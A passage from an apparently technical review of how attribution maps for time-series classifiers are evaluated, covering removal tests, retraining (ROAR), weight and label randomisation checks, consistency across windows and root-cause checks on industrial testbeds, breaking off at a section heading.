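In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim compared 16 kinds of replacement and seven attribution methods. They used convolutional networks on three data sets. FordA and FordB involve detecting anomalies in a sensor signal, and ElectricDevices has seven classes. They replaced more and more of each series, up to the top-ranked 75% of readings, and counted how many predictions changed class.

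On FordA, the most effective substitute was a value below the range of the data, applied to whole stretches of the series. With this substitute, plain gradients changed the most predictions (2,088 of 3,601), just ahead of KernelSHAP (2,049), but with zeros, occlusion changed the most. Schlegel and Keim compare the out-of-range value to an adversarial attack, which changes a prediction without showing how the network normally makes it. On ElectricDevices, KernelSHAP changed 8,906 of 8,926 predictions when the substitute was the data set's maximum, while Integrated Gradients did well only with the mean.

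Schlegel and Keim conclude that KernelSHAP gives the best attributions if time allows, but their evidence is weak because they did not compare it with a random ranking. KernelSHAP maps of long series can be mostly sampling noise, as the movement data in the previous section suggested, and putting extreme values at scattered points may change a prediction whether or not those points mattered. Counting changed predictions also doesn't show how much of the series had to be replaced to change them. On FordB, replacing the points KernelSHAP ranked highest with zeros changed 3,472 of 3,636 predictions, but usually only after a large part of the series had been replaced. The networks were badly overfitted (on FordB, accuracy was 0.99 on the training data and 0.70 on the test data), and the attributions were computed for training series.

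To make such details visible, Schlegel and Keim propose a "perturbation analysis card" for every combination of data set, attribution method and replacement. Each card shows:

- how many predictions changed, and from which class to which
- how many readings the analyst had to replace before each change
- how far the altered series were from the originals
- the skewness and mean of the attribution scores
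- the average series among the changed and the unchanged predictions.

The second and third entries would expose a method that succeeds only by badly distorting the input. The card would be more useful if it also included the same figures for a random ranking. Schlegel and Keim also advise combining the results from several replacements, but listing them separately seems better because an average would hide reversals like those on Wafer.

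### Classes that the test cannot disturb

Suppose a network labels a bearing "faulty" if it finds repeated knocks in the vibration signal and "healthy" otherwise. Replacing the knocks in a faulty window with zeros changes its label to "healthy", but zeroing any part of a healthy window leaves its label unchanged. So every map of a healthy window, even a perfect one, would get a removal score near zero.

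Baer and colleagues found this pattern on FordB. For one class, scores stayed close to zero whatever the substitute, while for the other they varied widely. To measure the imbalance, they subtract a penalty from the average score. For two classes with average scores DS₀ and DS₁, the adjusted score at full penalty is

DS − ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|.

If both classes have the same number of series, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class averages. On FordA, with InceptionTime as the classifier and zeros as the replacement values, occlusion had an average score of 0.205 and an adjusted score of −0.001. The sample had 300 series from each class, so the class averages must have been about 0.41 and 0, and the overall average was not close to either.

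The replacements with the highest average scores often had the largest gaps between classes. The best constant also depended on the data set and the network. For occlusion with InceptionTime on Wafer, with the series scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted score was −0.42 when the constant was −1.5 and 0.06 when it was 1.

Baer and colleagues attribute these effects to networks that associate certain values with one class. Schlegel and Keim similarly suspected that their FordB network recognised one class by a range of values and assigned everything else to the other. That cannot be the whole explanation for their network, because the two classes are about equally common. If every altered series fell into one class, about half of the predictions would have stayed the same, but alterations based on KernelSHAP changed 95% of them.

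Maintenance data make the problem worse because most windows are healthy. If the test barely works on healthy windows, the overall average will be low for every method, and small differences between methods will mean little. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting each class separately and using several substitutes that push the prediction towards different classes. For a healthy window, one substitute could be readings from a faulty machine.

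Models that predict remaining life can have the same problem, even though they don't predict classes. If removed values are replaced with training averages, replacing all of them gives the model the same input for every engine. If an engine's original prediction is already close to the prediction for that average input, the net change will be small, however good the attribution map is.

A difference between classes could also arise because the attribution method really does explain one of them better. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* investigates this using eight data sets of single-channel series with 150 steps, each with a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend planted at a random position. In class 1, the pattern was either twice as tall or twice as long as in class 0. The study scored maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients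 and occlusion both by their overlap with the planted pattern and by a removal test.

The overlap was better for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, while the removal score was better for class 0 in six. For individual series, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Because the overlap also differed between classes, the study concludes that the methods do explain some classes better than others. The detailed results suggest that the removal test also contributes to the difference between classes. These are the scores for Integrated Gradients on the trends of different height, with removed values replaced by zeros in the removal test.

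| Network | Overlap, class 0 | Overlap, class 1 | Removal, class 0 | Removal, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.074 | 0.278 | 0.446 | 0.051 |
| InceptionTime | 0.451 | 0.588 | −0.011 | 0.718 |

Overlap scores are better for class 1 in both networks, but removal scores are better for class 0 in one network and for class 1 in the other. The same switch occurs with occlusion. The data, the attribution methods and the substitute were the same, so the switch must come from the networks, which probably default to different classes when the trend disappears. Overlap scores are also ambiguous, because a network may use only part of a planted pattern, such as the edge of a level shift.

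### Redundant sensors

A model that returns the larger of two sensor readings, f = max(x1, x2), outputs 1 when both sensors read 1. With a baseline of zero, occlusion gives each sensor zero attribution because replacing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, yet replacing both lowers it by 1. The Shapley value gives each sensor 0.5, because the first sensor added to the baseline raises the output by 1, the second adds nothing, and each sensor comes first in half of the orderings.

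A removal test can give this reasonable explanation a poor score. Suppose the model also uses a third sensor, f = max(x1, x2) + 0.3 × x3, and all three read 1. The Shapley values for x1, x2 and x3 are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so x3 ranks last. Occlusion gives 0, 0 and 0.3, so x3 ranks first. The table shows how far the output is from its original value of 1.3 as the analyst removes the sensors in each order, or restores them to an empty window.

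| Sensors removed or restored | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Shapley order | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Deletion, occlusion order | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Insertion, Shapley order | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Insertion, occlusion order | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A higher score is better in the deletion test, and a lower score is better in the insertion test. With one sensor, occlusion scores better than Shapley values on deletion and worse on insertion. With two sensors, both results reverse. A study that reported only one of these four comparisons could favor either method, depending on which one it reported.

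The analyst can detect redundancy by replacing sensors in pairs as well as individually. With 17 channels, this takes 136 more runs per window, one for each pair. If replacing two sensors together changes the output much more than replacing either one alone, they are probably substitutes for each other, and the analyst can treat them as a group. Neighbouring time steps often carry nearly the same information, so the analyst can test and group them in the same way.

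### Contributions that cancel

Suppose a model adds up four cells, which contribute 5, −5, 1 and 1 to its output of 2. An accurate ranking by absolute score puts the first two cells on top, but removing both leaves the output unchanged because their contributions cancel. Removing the other two changes the output by 2, so the reverse ranking would score better on the removal test.

Jang and colleagues argue that this flaw has led the field to favour methods whose highest-scored cells all push in the same direction. Their cumulative prediction difference (CPD), introduced earlier, avoids it by counting every change along the way. If x(k) is the window without its k top-ranked cells and F returns the probabilities of all classes, the score after K removals is

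CPD = Σ ‖F(x(k)) − F(x(k+1))‖₁, where k runs from 0 to K − 1.

In the example, the accurate ranking gets 5 + 5 = 10 after two cells and the reversed one gets 1 + 1 = 2. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) makes the same calculation for the lowest-ranked cells, so a low value is good.

The effect on published rankings can be large. Jang and colleagues explained a network that uses hospital records to predict deaths. They replaced 10% of the cells at once and counted how many predictions stayed the same, then calculated CPD for the first 50 cells.

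| Method | Predictions unchanged (low is good) | CPD (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by absolute score | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by signed score | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

The first two rows use the same attribution scores. Sorting them by sign made Integrated Gradients the best method by the older measure but lowered its CPD. In the CPP results, removing the cells that Extrmask and ContraLSP ranked lowest could still change the predictions substantially. Jang and colleagues' explanation is that mask methods tend to give negative contributors a score of zero.

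CPD adds up the output's changes at every step, so it can be larger than the difference between the first and last outputs. It cannot exceed the total fall if the predicted probability only falls, but that limit does not apply when the probability goes up and down, and an erratic response to off-data inputs also raises the score. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating positive and negative cells can inflate CPD, and say that methods should not use the signs to order the cells. Their main comparisons do not include a random order, which would show how much of a score comes from such movement. With zeros as the substitute, TIMING scored 1% to 35% higher than Integrated Gradients on five real data sets but 110% higher on the multivariate Boiler data (1.58 compared with 0.75), and it is unclear how much of that larger lead comes from a better ranking.

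A simpler precaution is to remove positive and negative contributors in separate tests. The C-MAPSS study in the previous section ranked cells by absolute score and measured the net change, so the effects of removing some cells may have cancelled out.

### Retraining after removal

All the tests so far give the network windows unlike those it learned from. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to remove this difference by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

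1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of each example with average values.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data, and repeat for other shares and for a random ranking.

Hooker and colleagues showed, using images, how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a network's accuracy. A network classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the first network's unfamiliarity with the altered images, not from missing information. With retraining, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that use the squares or the variance of gradients from noisy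 copies of the image did much better.

One objection to the removal test is that the retrained network is a different model from the original. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original. They also admit that when inputs are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. In the previous section's example, a wear model retrained without the outside thermometer can switch to vibration. As a partial remedy, they suggest hiding any inputs the original model is known to ignore before retraining. In the compressor example, this would mean hiding the vibration sensor. Neural networks rarely ignore an input completely, so the remedy would seldom apply to them.

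Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data, but the result illustrates the objection better than it supports the method. They generated 16 inputs, only four of which carried the signal, and fitted a linear model. Their worst-case ranking put the other 12 first. Removing these 12 without retraining quickly ruined the accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until they started removing the informative inputs. They concluded that the test without retraining had failed, because it made a wrong ranking look right. In their formula, however, all 16 inputs share a noise term much larger than the signal, so the best linear model uses the 12 uninformative inputs to cancel it. These inputs are suppressor variables, and the original model did depend on them. The test without retraining correctly detected this dependence, while ROAR correctly identified which inputs carry information.

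Retraining also seems to favor attribution maps that mark connected areas. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps of images before using them. Blurring a map without access to the network cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because a blurred map removes connected areas. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels in each bird photograph, a retrained network was still 71% accurate, but accuracy fell to 28% when they removed one random rectangle of the same total size. Sensor readings that change slowly should behave the same way, so a retraining test needs a control that removes random stretches of time.

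The test can also mislead because each example has its own attribution map. If the maps always mark late cycles in faulty windows and early cycles in healthy ones, the position of the removed readings reveals the class. A retrained network could learn this pattern and remain accurate even if no useful readings were left.

### Training the model to tolerate gaps

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object to retraining because a network trained on altered data may not use the same inputs as the original. They instead altered the data during the initial training, replacing a random share of the series (0 to 80%) in every batch with noise in blocks of one to seven time steps. They then applied the attribution methods to this network and used the same kind of noise in the removal test, so the network had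 already been trained on similar alterations.

They measured the relative fall in the predicted probability S, which is (S(X) − S(X′)) / S(X) for an altered window X′. Their main score is the area under the curve of this fall as they replace cells from the highest score down. They replaced only cells with positive scores, which largely avoids cancellation. A second score combines this area, T, with the area B for the opposite order, which should be small:

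T (1 − B) / (T + 1 − B).

Turbé and colleagues call this a harmonic mean, but the formula lacks the usual factor of 2, so a perfect map scores 0.5 instead of 1.

They tested six methods on FordA, heart recordings (ECG) and synthetic data with six channels. In the synthetic data, two channels each contain a short sine wave, and the class depends on whether the sum of the two frequencies exceeds a threshold. The table gives the main score for four of the methods and a random ranking. Bi-LSTM is a recurrent network that reads the series in both directions.

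| Network and data | Shapley sampling | Integrated Gradients | DeepSHAP | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, synthetic | 0.554 | 0.480 | 0.439 | 0.291 | 0.302 |
| Bi-LSTM, FordA | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.296 | 0.207 | 0.181 |
| Bi-LSTM, ECG | 0.348 | 0.326 | 0.156 | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| Convolutional, synthetic | 0.757 | 0.659 | 0.717 | 0.335 | 0.312 |
| Convolutional, FordA | 0.499 | 0.485 | 0.487 | 0.247 | 0.214 |
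| Convolutional, ECG | 0.341 | 0.313 | 0.465 | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| Transformer, synthetic | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.800 | 0.362 | 0.407 |
| Transformer, FordA | 0.650 | 0.438 | 0.330 | 0.272 | 0.248 |
| Transformer, ECG | 0.619 | 0.581 | 0.539 | 0.150 | 0.156 |

Shapley sampling had the highest score in eight of the nine cases, once in a tie with GradientSHAP. KernelSHAP had the lowest score of the six methods in all nine, and in four it did worse than the random ranking. On FordA, where Schlegel and Keim found KernelSHAP to be nearly the best, it was only slightly better than random. This supports the suspicion that its success in their study came from damage the substitutes did.

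Turbé and colleagues also checked whether attribution scores are proportional to the effect of removing the cells. If a set of cells holds 30% of the positive attribution, removing it should cause about 30% of the fall in the model's output. No method met this standard, so they advise reading the scores as a ranking. A mismatch is expected in models with interactions. In the running example, Integrated Gradients gives A2 a score of 3, but setting A2 to zero changes the output by 6.

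Training a network on inputs with randomly placed gaps does not rule out unfamiliar inputs as the cause of a fall in its output, although proponents of the method claim it does. The test removes exactly the readings that matter most, which random gaps would seldom do. The training also has to happen before the model goes into service. An engineer who trains a second, gap-tolerant network to test the maps of an existing one is again studying a different model. A network that learns to manage without any given stretch of readings may also spread its reliance over more of them.

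### Claims that a removal score can support

A removal score on an unchanged model can still show that the model's output responds more strongly to losing the highlighted readings than to losing others, provided the test includes a random control with gaps of similar length. The result holds for the substitute values used and for the classes in which the test shifted the prediction.

Engineers can choose substitute values that represent real faults: zero for a lost signal, the last reading repeated for a frozen sensor, or a constant offset for drift. The resulting windows may still be unlike the training data, but the network could receive them in service, so its response to them matters. The test then directly measures how far each fault would shift the prediction.

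A low score on the removal test is weaker evidence about the attribution map than a high score. The map may be wrong, but the score may also be low because a duplicate sensor supplies the same information, or because the window already belongs to the class that the substitute suggests. To compare two sensors, an engineer can replace each whole channel with several substitutes, both alone and together with the channels most closely related to it. If the order of the two sensors changes with the substitute, the model's reliance on them has no single ranking, and the engineer should report the results for each substitute separately.

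## Tests that change the model, the labels or the window

Randomisation checks change the model and keep the input fixed, the reverse of removal tests. If replacing an RUL network's trained weights with random numbers hardly changes its attribution map, the map cannot have shown much about what the network learned.

### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and five co-authors introduced these checks for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The weight check works as follows:

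1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values, and compute the map again for the same input.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by rank correlation, which is 1 if the cells are in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

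Some researchers start randomising from the input side instead, or randomise one layer at a time. The label check retrains the network on shuffled labels. A large network can memorise these labels, but it learns no general link between readings and faults, so its maps should not resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels.

A method that coloured each reading by its distance from the sensor's average would fail both checks, because it doesn't use the model. Passing the checks shows much less than failing them, since a method that returned random numbers would pass. So would one that always highlighted the sensor the model used least, because new weights would change which sensor that was.

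### Two sets of results from 2022

In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) ran both checks on 12 attribution methods. They used a time-series adaptation of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional and three dense layers. Their published correlations are for CharacterTrajectories, a set of handwriting recordings with three channels, 182 time steps and 20 classes.

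Randomising only the upper layers reduced the rank correlation between the new maps and the originals by 0.5 or more for most methods. The exception was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed close to the originals until the randomisation reached the lower layers. For a machine's sensor data, such a map might show which shapes in the signal the early filters respond to, but not which of those shapes the network classifies as a fault. Randomising the first layer alone made every method's map unrelated to its original.

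In the label check, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.2. Mercier and colleagues conclude that plain gradients, KernelSHAP and Dynamask depend most on the labels, because their correlations were about a third of those for Integrated Gradients and three other methods. KernelSHAP's low correlation may just be noise, since its maps also agreed poorly with every other method's on the correctly trained network. The check also needs a lower reference point than a correlation of 1, because two networks trained on the same correct labels from different seeds can produce quite different maps. On C-MAPSS, the correlation between such networks' maps was about 0.6.

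In one of their examples, a single spike determined the window's label, and Integrated Gradients marked the spike even for a network trained on shuffled labels. This may not be a failure, because with a zero baseline each score includes the reading's distance from the average, so a tall spike will get a high score from almost any network that responds to it.

In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) applied six quality measures to nine attribution methods. They ran the cascading weight check on two convolutional networks and six public data sets, one of them multivariate. The maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP consistently changed, while those from guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM (which combines it with Grad-CAM) and LRP often stayed similar. This matches the result for guided backpropagation on the handwriting data. But random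 maps also did well, and on FordB they scored a relatively high 0.57 on a removal test.

Löffler and colleagues suggest screening methods by removal and randomisation first, then by whether their maps differ between classes and remain stable under input noise. For one network on FordB, only plain gradients and LIME passed. Integrated Gradients was rejected because its maps for the most and least likely classes were too similar. That seems a weak reason, because FordB has only two classes, whose probabilities add up to 1. If the maps had explained those probabilities, the scores for one class would have been the exact negatives of the scores for the other. The maps must have explained something else, such as the raw class scores, or ignored the signs. Two raw scores can share a large component that makes their maps similar but doesn't affect which class is predicted.

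Löffler and colleagues' most industrial data came from a nine-channel motion and magnetic sensor that recorded work with an electric screwdriver. The networks had to label the activity at every time step. The researchers discarded the time steps with low attribution and measured how much of each activity the remaining labels covered. On U-Time, a convolutional network with 83% accuracy, Grad-CAM's score was nearly perfect, while KernelSHAP's maps looked random. No method worked reliably on a recurrent network with 85% accuracy.

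This measure favours maps that highlight a lot. A map with the same score everywhere would discard nothing and do as well as the network's own labels allow. This probably helped Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth. The measure also considers only time, so it doesn't test whether a map marked the right channel.

### How an accurate map can fail

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the weight check and removal tests rank methods differently. On photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the weight check but clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in a removal test that blurred the highest-ranked regions. The researchers give two main reasons for the difference.

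One is that the check rewards noise. Many studies compare maps by structural similarity, which for two patches with equal means is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients of deep networks often resemble noise, so they do well on this measure whether or not they describe the network.

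The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the model intact. Suppose the first layer of an engine model ignores 10 of its 17 channels. Scrambling the layers above it cannot make the output depend on those 10, so an accurate map must keep them at zero. Even if the order of the other seven becomes random, the rank correlation over all 17 channels still averages 0.91, counting the zeros as ties. The method would appear to fail the check even though its map changed as much as it should.

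Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with such connections, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. An accurate map should therefore have stayed similar too.

The size of the readings has a similar effect. In a linear model with random weights and two inputs, one reading 10 and the other 1, gradient × input gives the larger reading the higher absolute score in 94% of random draws. This is correct, because that reading usually contributes more to the output. With signed scores, the order is as likely to reverse as to stay the same. This may explain why Integrated Gradients failed the original check with absolute scores but passed it with signed ones, a result that Binder and colleagues cite from Sundararajan and Taly.

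*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) criticised the choice of data in sanity checks. According to Binder and colleagues' summary, some methods failed because of the task, not because they ignored the model's weights. Sensor maps could fail for the same reason on a data set in which every important event is a tall spike.

None of these critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues recommend using the check only to test whether randomisation changes a method's maps at all, not to rank methods that pass. They also suggest comparing scores only for inputs that the intact layers respond to. In the engine example, the average correlation over the seven remaining channels would then be zero, as it should be. Their second refinement is to separate out the part of the output that bypasses the randomised layers and test only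 the map of the rest. Both refinements depend on the architecture, so they are harder to apply than the original check. A simpler addition would be to report the change in the model's outputs alongside the change in the map.

In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) randomised the weights of a network that predicted wine quality. The attributions from removal-based methods, which include occlusion and Shapley values, diverged from the originals faster than those from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. This shows that removal-based methods depend on the weights, but not that they describe the network better.

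### The same reading in overlapping windows

A monitoring system usually moves its window forward one step at a time, so each reading appears in many windows and gets a new score in each. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether these scores agree. They placed each series from five single-channel data sets in a larger four-channel window and filled the rest with random noise. The real series covered three-fifths of one channel, at the beginning, middle or end. They trained three networks on all three placements and compared how each saliency map ranked the real readings.

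They also swapped the real channel with a noise channel, trained new networks on the result and checked whether the scores moved with the channel. The table shows the range of average agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, over five data sets and three methods: Integrated Gradients, feature ablation (a form of occlusion) and feature permutation, which replaces values with shuffled ones. A τ of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs of readings are in the same order in both maps, and a τ of 0 means that 50% are.

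| Network | τ, series moved in time | τ, channels exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.475 to 0.954 | 0.446 to 0.973 |
| TCN | −0.031 to 0.475 | 0.068 to 0.680 |
| Transformer | −0.110 to 0.315 | 0.042 to 0.535 |

For the TCN and the Transformer, the order of the readings often changed almost completely. Accurate maps can also disagree like this, although Balestra and colleagues treat it as a flaw in the explanations. For example, the earlier model multiplies the rise in A by the latest B. If A reads 1, 3 and 5 over three steps and B reads 4, 2 and 2, the model outputs 4 both for the window of steps 1 and 2 and for the window of steps 2 and 3. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives A's reading at step 2 a score of 3 in the first window, where it is the end of the rise, and −3 in the second, where it is the start. Both scores are correct, but they average to zero, so an engineer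 who averaged them would conclude that the reading did not matter.

In this example, each sensor's scores sum to 2 in both windows. Whole-sensor scores may therefore be more consistent across windows than cell scores, although Balestra and colleagues compared only cell scores. Comparing a reading's scores across windows also makes most sense when the model's output is similar in both.

For the exchange test, Balestra and colleagues trained new networks, so their figures combine any effect of exchanging channels with the ordinary variation between training runs. Retraining without an exchange would have shown how large that variation was. Exchanging two channels in both the data and the network's first-layer weights requires no retraining. The network then computes the same outputs, and occlusion and Integrated Gradients give exactly the exchanged map.

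Lin and colleagues prove how far a change of model can move Shapley values. If two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, the two sets of scores for d inputs differ by at most

2 × √d × ε,

measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences. For a single sensor, the limit is 2ε. If an update never changes the predicted life by more than 2 cycles, no sensor's score can change by more than 4. With a fixed baseline or marginal values, however, the models have to be this close on every possible input, including off-data ones. The compressor models D − O and V do not meet this condition. For conditional values, agreement on real readings is enough.

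### Stable maps that miss the signal

The LSTM in Balestra and colleagues' study had by far the most consistent maps because they mostly marked the last time steps, regardless of where the real series was. On the Power Demand data, feature permutation had a τ of 0.94 across placements, yet its top-ranked cells included at most 4% of the real readings. The real series filled 15% of the window, so picking the same number of cells at random would have found more. Balestra and colleagues do not report the networks' accuracy, so this LSTM may have failed to learn the task, and the map may have been faithful to it. Even then, the map's stability would have misled an engineer looking for informative readings.

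By contrast, feature ablation with the Transformer on the same data found between 83% and 93% of the real readings, but ranked them in an unrelated order from one placement to the next (τ = −0.05). This unstable map would have been much more useful to an engineer who wanted to know which channel mattered.

Feature permutation repeatedly found almost exactly 25% of the real readings. Only one channel in four was real, so a map that marked whole time steps within the right period would get this figure. If feature permutation did this, it made the same mistake that Ismail and colleagues found in 2020.

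### Adding noise to the readings

Input-noise tests add small random changes to a window, recompute the map and measure how much it changed. Mercier and colleagues did this for one window per data set. The table shows their results for the handwriting data. It also shows the share of readings that restored 90% of the network's predictions when added to an empty window in ranked order.

| Method | Change under noise | Readings needed |
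|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.000 | 55% |
| Occlusion | 0.017 | 19% |
| Gradient | 0.113 | 34% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.114 | 12% |
| Shapley sampling | 0.392 | 12% |
| GradientSHAP | 0.661 | 15% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.941 | 15% |

Dynamask's map did not change at all in the noise test, but its ranking was the least useful for restoring the predictions. Mercier and colleagues attribute both results to Dynamask's all-or-nothing scores. A map that was the same for every window would also score perfectly on the noise test.

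The three methods at the bottom of the table use random draws, which may cause much of the change in their maps. GradientSHAP is built on Integrated Gradients, yet its map changed almost six times as much. Running a method twice without noise would show how much the draws contribute.

Löffler and colleagues, by contrast, found KernelSHAP fairly robust. They had it score at most 50 stretches of time on their shorter series, which reduces sampling noise. Their formula also measures the absolute change in the map, so unless they rescaled the maps first, a method with small scores would look more stable than one with large scores.

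A map should sometimes change when slight noise is added to the window. If a model returns the larger of two readings, 1.00 and 0.99, the noise can change which one is larger. The gradient then moves from one sensor to the other, and it is correct both before and after. Lin and colleagues show that the model's smoothness limits such changes for removal-based methods. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance between windows, Shapley values with a fixed baseline or marginal replacement change by at most 2L√d per unit. In their experiments, networks trained with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had more stable scores.

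Conditional Shapley values have a weaker guarantee when sensors are strongly correlated, because a small change in one sensor's reading can greatly change the expected readings of the others. The guaranteed limit then includes an extra term that grows with the correlation. For two standardised thermometers, that term is more than three times as large at a correlation of 0.99 as at 0.9.

The size of the noise also needs a justification. *From Movements to Metrics*, a study of activity recognition from body-joint positions, kept its changes to the data within the motion sensor's error tolerance. An engineer could take the tolerance from an instrument's data sheet, so that the test reflects errors that will occur in use.

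### Agreement between methods

Agreement between two methods means little if they do nearly the same calculation, though engineers often trust a map more when a second method gives a similar one. In Mercier and colleagues' study, feature ablation and feature permutation had identical results, to the last published digit, for noise, smoothness and the readings needed to restore predictions. The software may well have made the same replacements under both names.

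Different attribution methods can agree on a misleading result when they share a baseline. For the model (A2 − A1) × B2, Integrated Gradients gave A a score of zero when A's actual readings were used as its baseline. Occlusion and Shapley values would also give zero, because none of the three methods would change A's readings. An engineer might take the three zeros as independent evidence that the model ignores A, but the gradient, which uses no baseline, gives both of A's cells nonzero scores. The same problem occurs whenever a sensor reads exactly its training average and that average is the baseline.

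The preprint *Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR* (2025) compared rankings by Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling with the model's accuracy after setting all channels of one sensor to zero, without retraining. The model was an LSTM that classified windows of 500 time steps and 23 channels with an accuracy of 0.982. The data came from the MHEALTH data set, in which ten volunteers performed 12 activities with sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle.

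| Sensor | Share of Integrated Gradients | Shapley ranking | Accuracy with sensor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist accelerometer | 48.6% | first | 0.824 |
| Chest accelerometer | 22.2% | third | 0.881 |
| Ankle accelerometer | 18.2% | second | 0.830 |
| Ankle magnetometer | 3.4% | among the lowest three | 0.511 |
| Wrist magnetometer | 2.7% | among the lowest three | 0.877 |
| Chest ECG | 0.6% | among the lowest three | 0.982 |

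Both attribution methods rank the accelerometers highest and the ankle magnetometer low, yet setting the ankle magnetometer to zero hurt the network's performance by far the most. The preprint acknowledges this exception but still presents the methods' overall agreement as strong evidence that the rankings are right. It suggests that the magnetometer may act as a gate that the network needs, even though the sensor's average attribution score is small.

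A low attribution score does not mean that a sensor can safely fail. If a model's output is the product of ten sensor readings, all equal to 1, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline both give each sensor a score of 0.1. Yet setting any one reading to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. The scores are low because both methods have to divide the output among all the sensors that are jointly necessary.

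Averaging over activities probably also hid the magnetometer's role. Without it, accuracy fell by about 1.00 for jogging and 0.77 for running, but much less for some other activities. The global Integrated Gradients ranking came from only 16 windows, so few of them can have been recorded during running. In the separate maps for running, the ankle magnetometer was one of the most prominent sensors. Resampling the windows 1,000 times never changed the top three sensors, but this only measures the uncertainty from the choice of windows and cannot detect problems with the baseline or with averaging over activities.

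The accuracy test is also imperfect. A magnetometer on a moving ankle still measures the Earth's magnetic field, so replacing its signal with zeros on all three axes may give the model an input unlike the real data. It would be useful to repeat the test with real readings from another activity in place of the zeros.

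## Water plants and chemical processes where the manipulated sensor is known

Unlike the tests discussed so far, the SWaT and WADI water testbeds and the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant have a known manipulated sensor, so researchers can check whether an explanation of an alarm identifies it.

This tests root cause, not faithfulness. A faithful map fails the test if the detector reacted only to the knock-on effects of an attack.

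### Contribution plots and smearing

Process engineers faced this problem long before they used neural networks. In statistical process monitoring, they often describe normal operation with principal component analysis, which finds how sensors usually vary together. For each new set of readings, the software finds the closest normal pattern and adds up the squared differences. A contribution plot shows each sensor's squared difference as a bar, and engineers look for the fault at the sensor with the tallest bar.

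Suppose thermometer A sits beside a burner and thermometers B and C sit on the outer shell. When the burner runs hotter, A rises by 3 degrees for every degree on B and C. Every normal pattern, measured from the sensors' averages, therefore has the form (3a, a, a). Now suppose A fails and reads 11 degrees too high while B and C stay at their averages. The closest normal pattern to (11, 0, 0) is (9, 3, 3), so the differences are 2, −3 and −3. The bars show the squared differences, 4, 9 and 9, so the two healthy thermometers have taller bars than the faulty one.

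Engineers call this smearing. The model uses all the readings to work out what is normal, so one false reading shifts the expected values of every sensor linked to it. Here the closest pattern is a hotter burner, which makes B and C look too cold. A network that predicts the next reading from earlier ones avoids this at the first step of a fault, because the false reading doesn't enter its input window until the next step.

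Attribution can correct the ranking in this example. Gradient × input, applied to the total squared error of 22, gives A a score of 44 and gives B and C scores of 0 because they are at their averages. Shapley values with the averages as baseline attribute all 22 to A.

Shapley values have this advantage only when the detector's score depends on combinations of channels. Some detectors model each sensor separately and add up the errors, so restoring a sensor's readings changes the total by the same amount regardless of which other sensors have been restored. The sensor's Shapley value is then its own error minus the error that its baseline readings would cause, which can be calculated directly instead of by sampling thousands of subsets.

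### Five detectors and 156 manipulations

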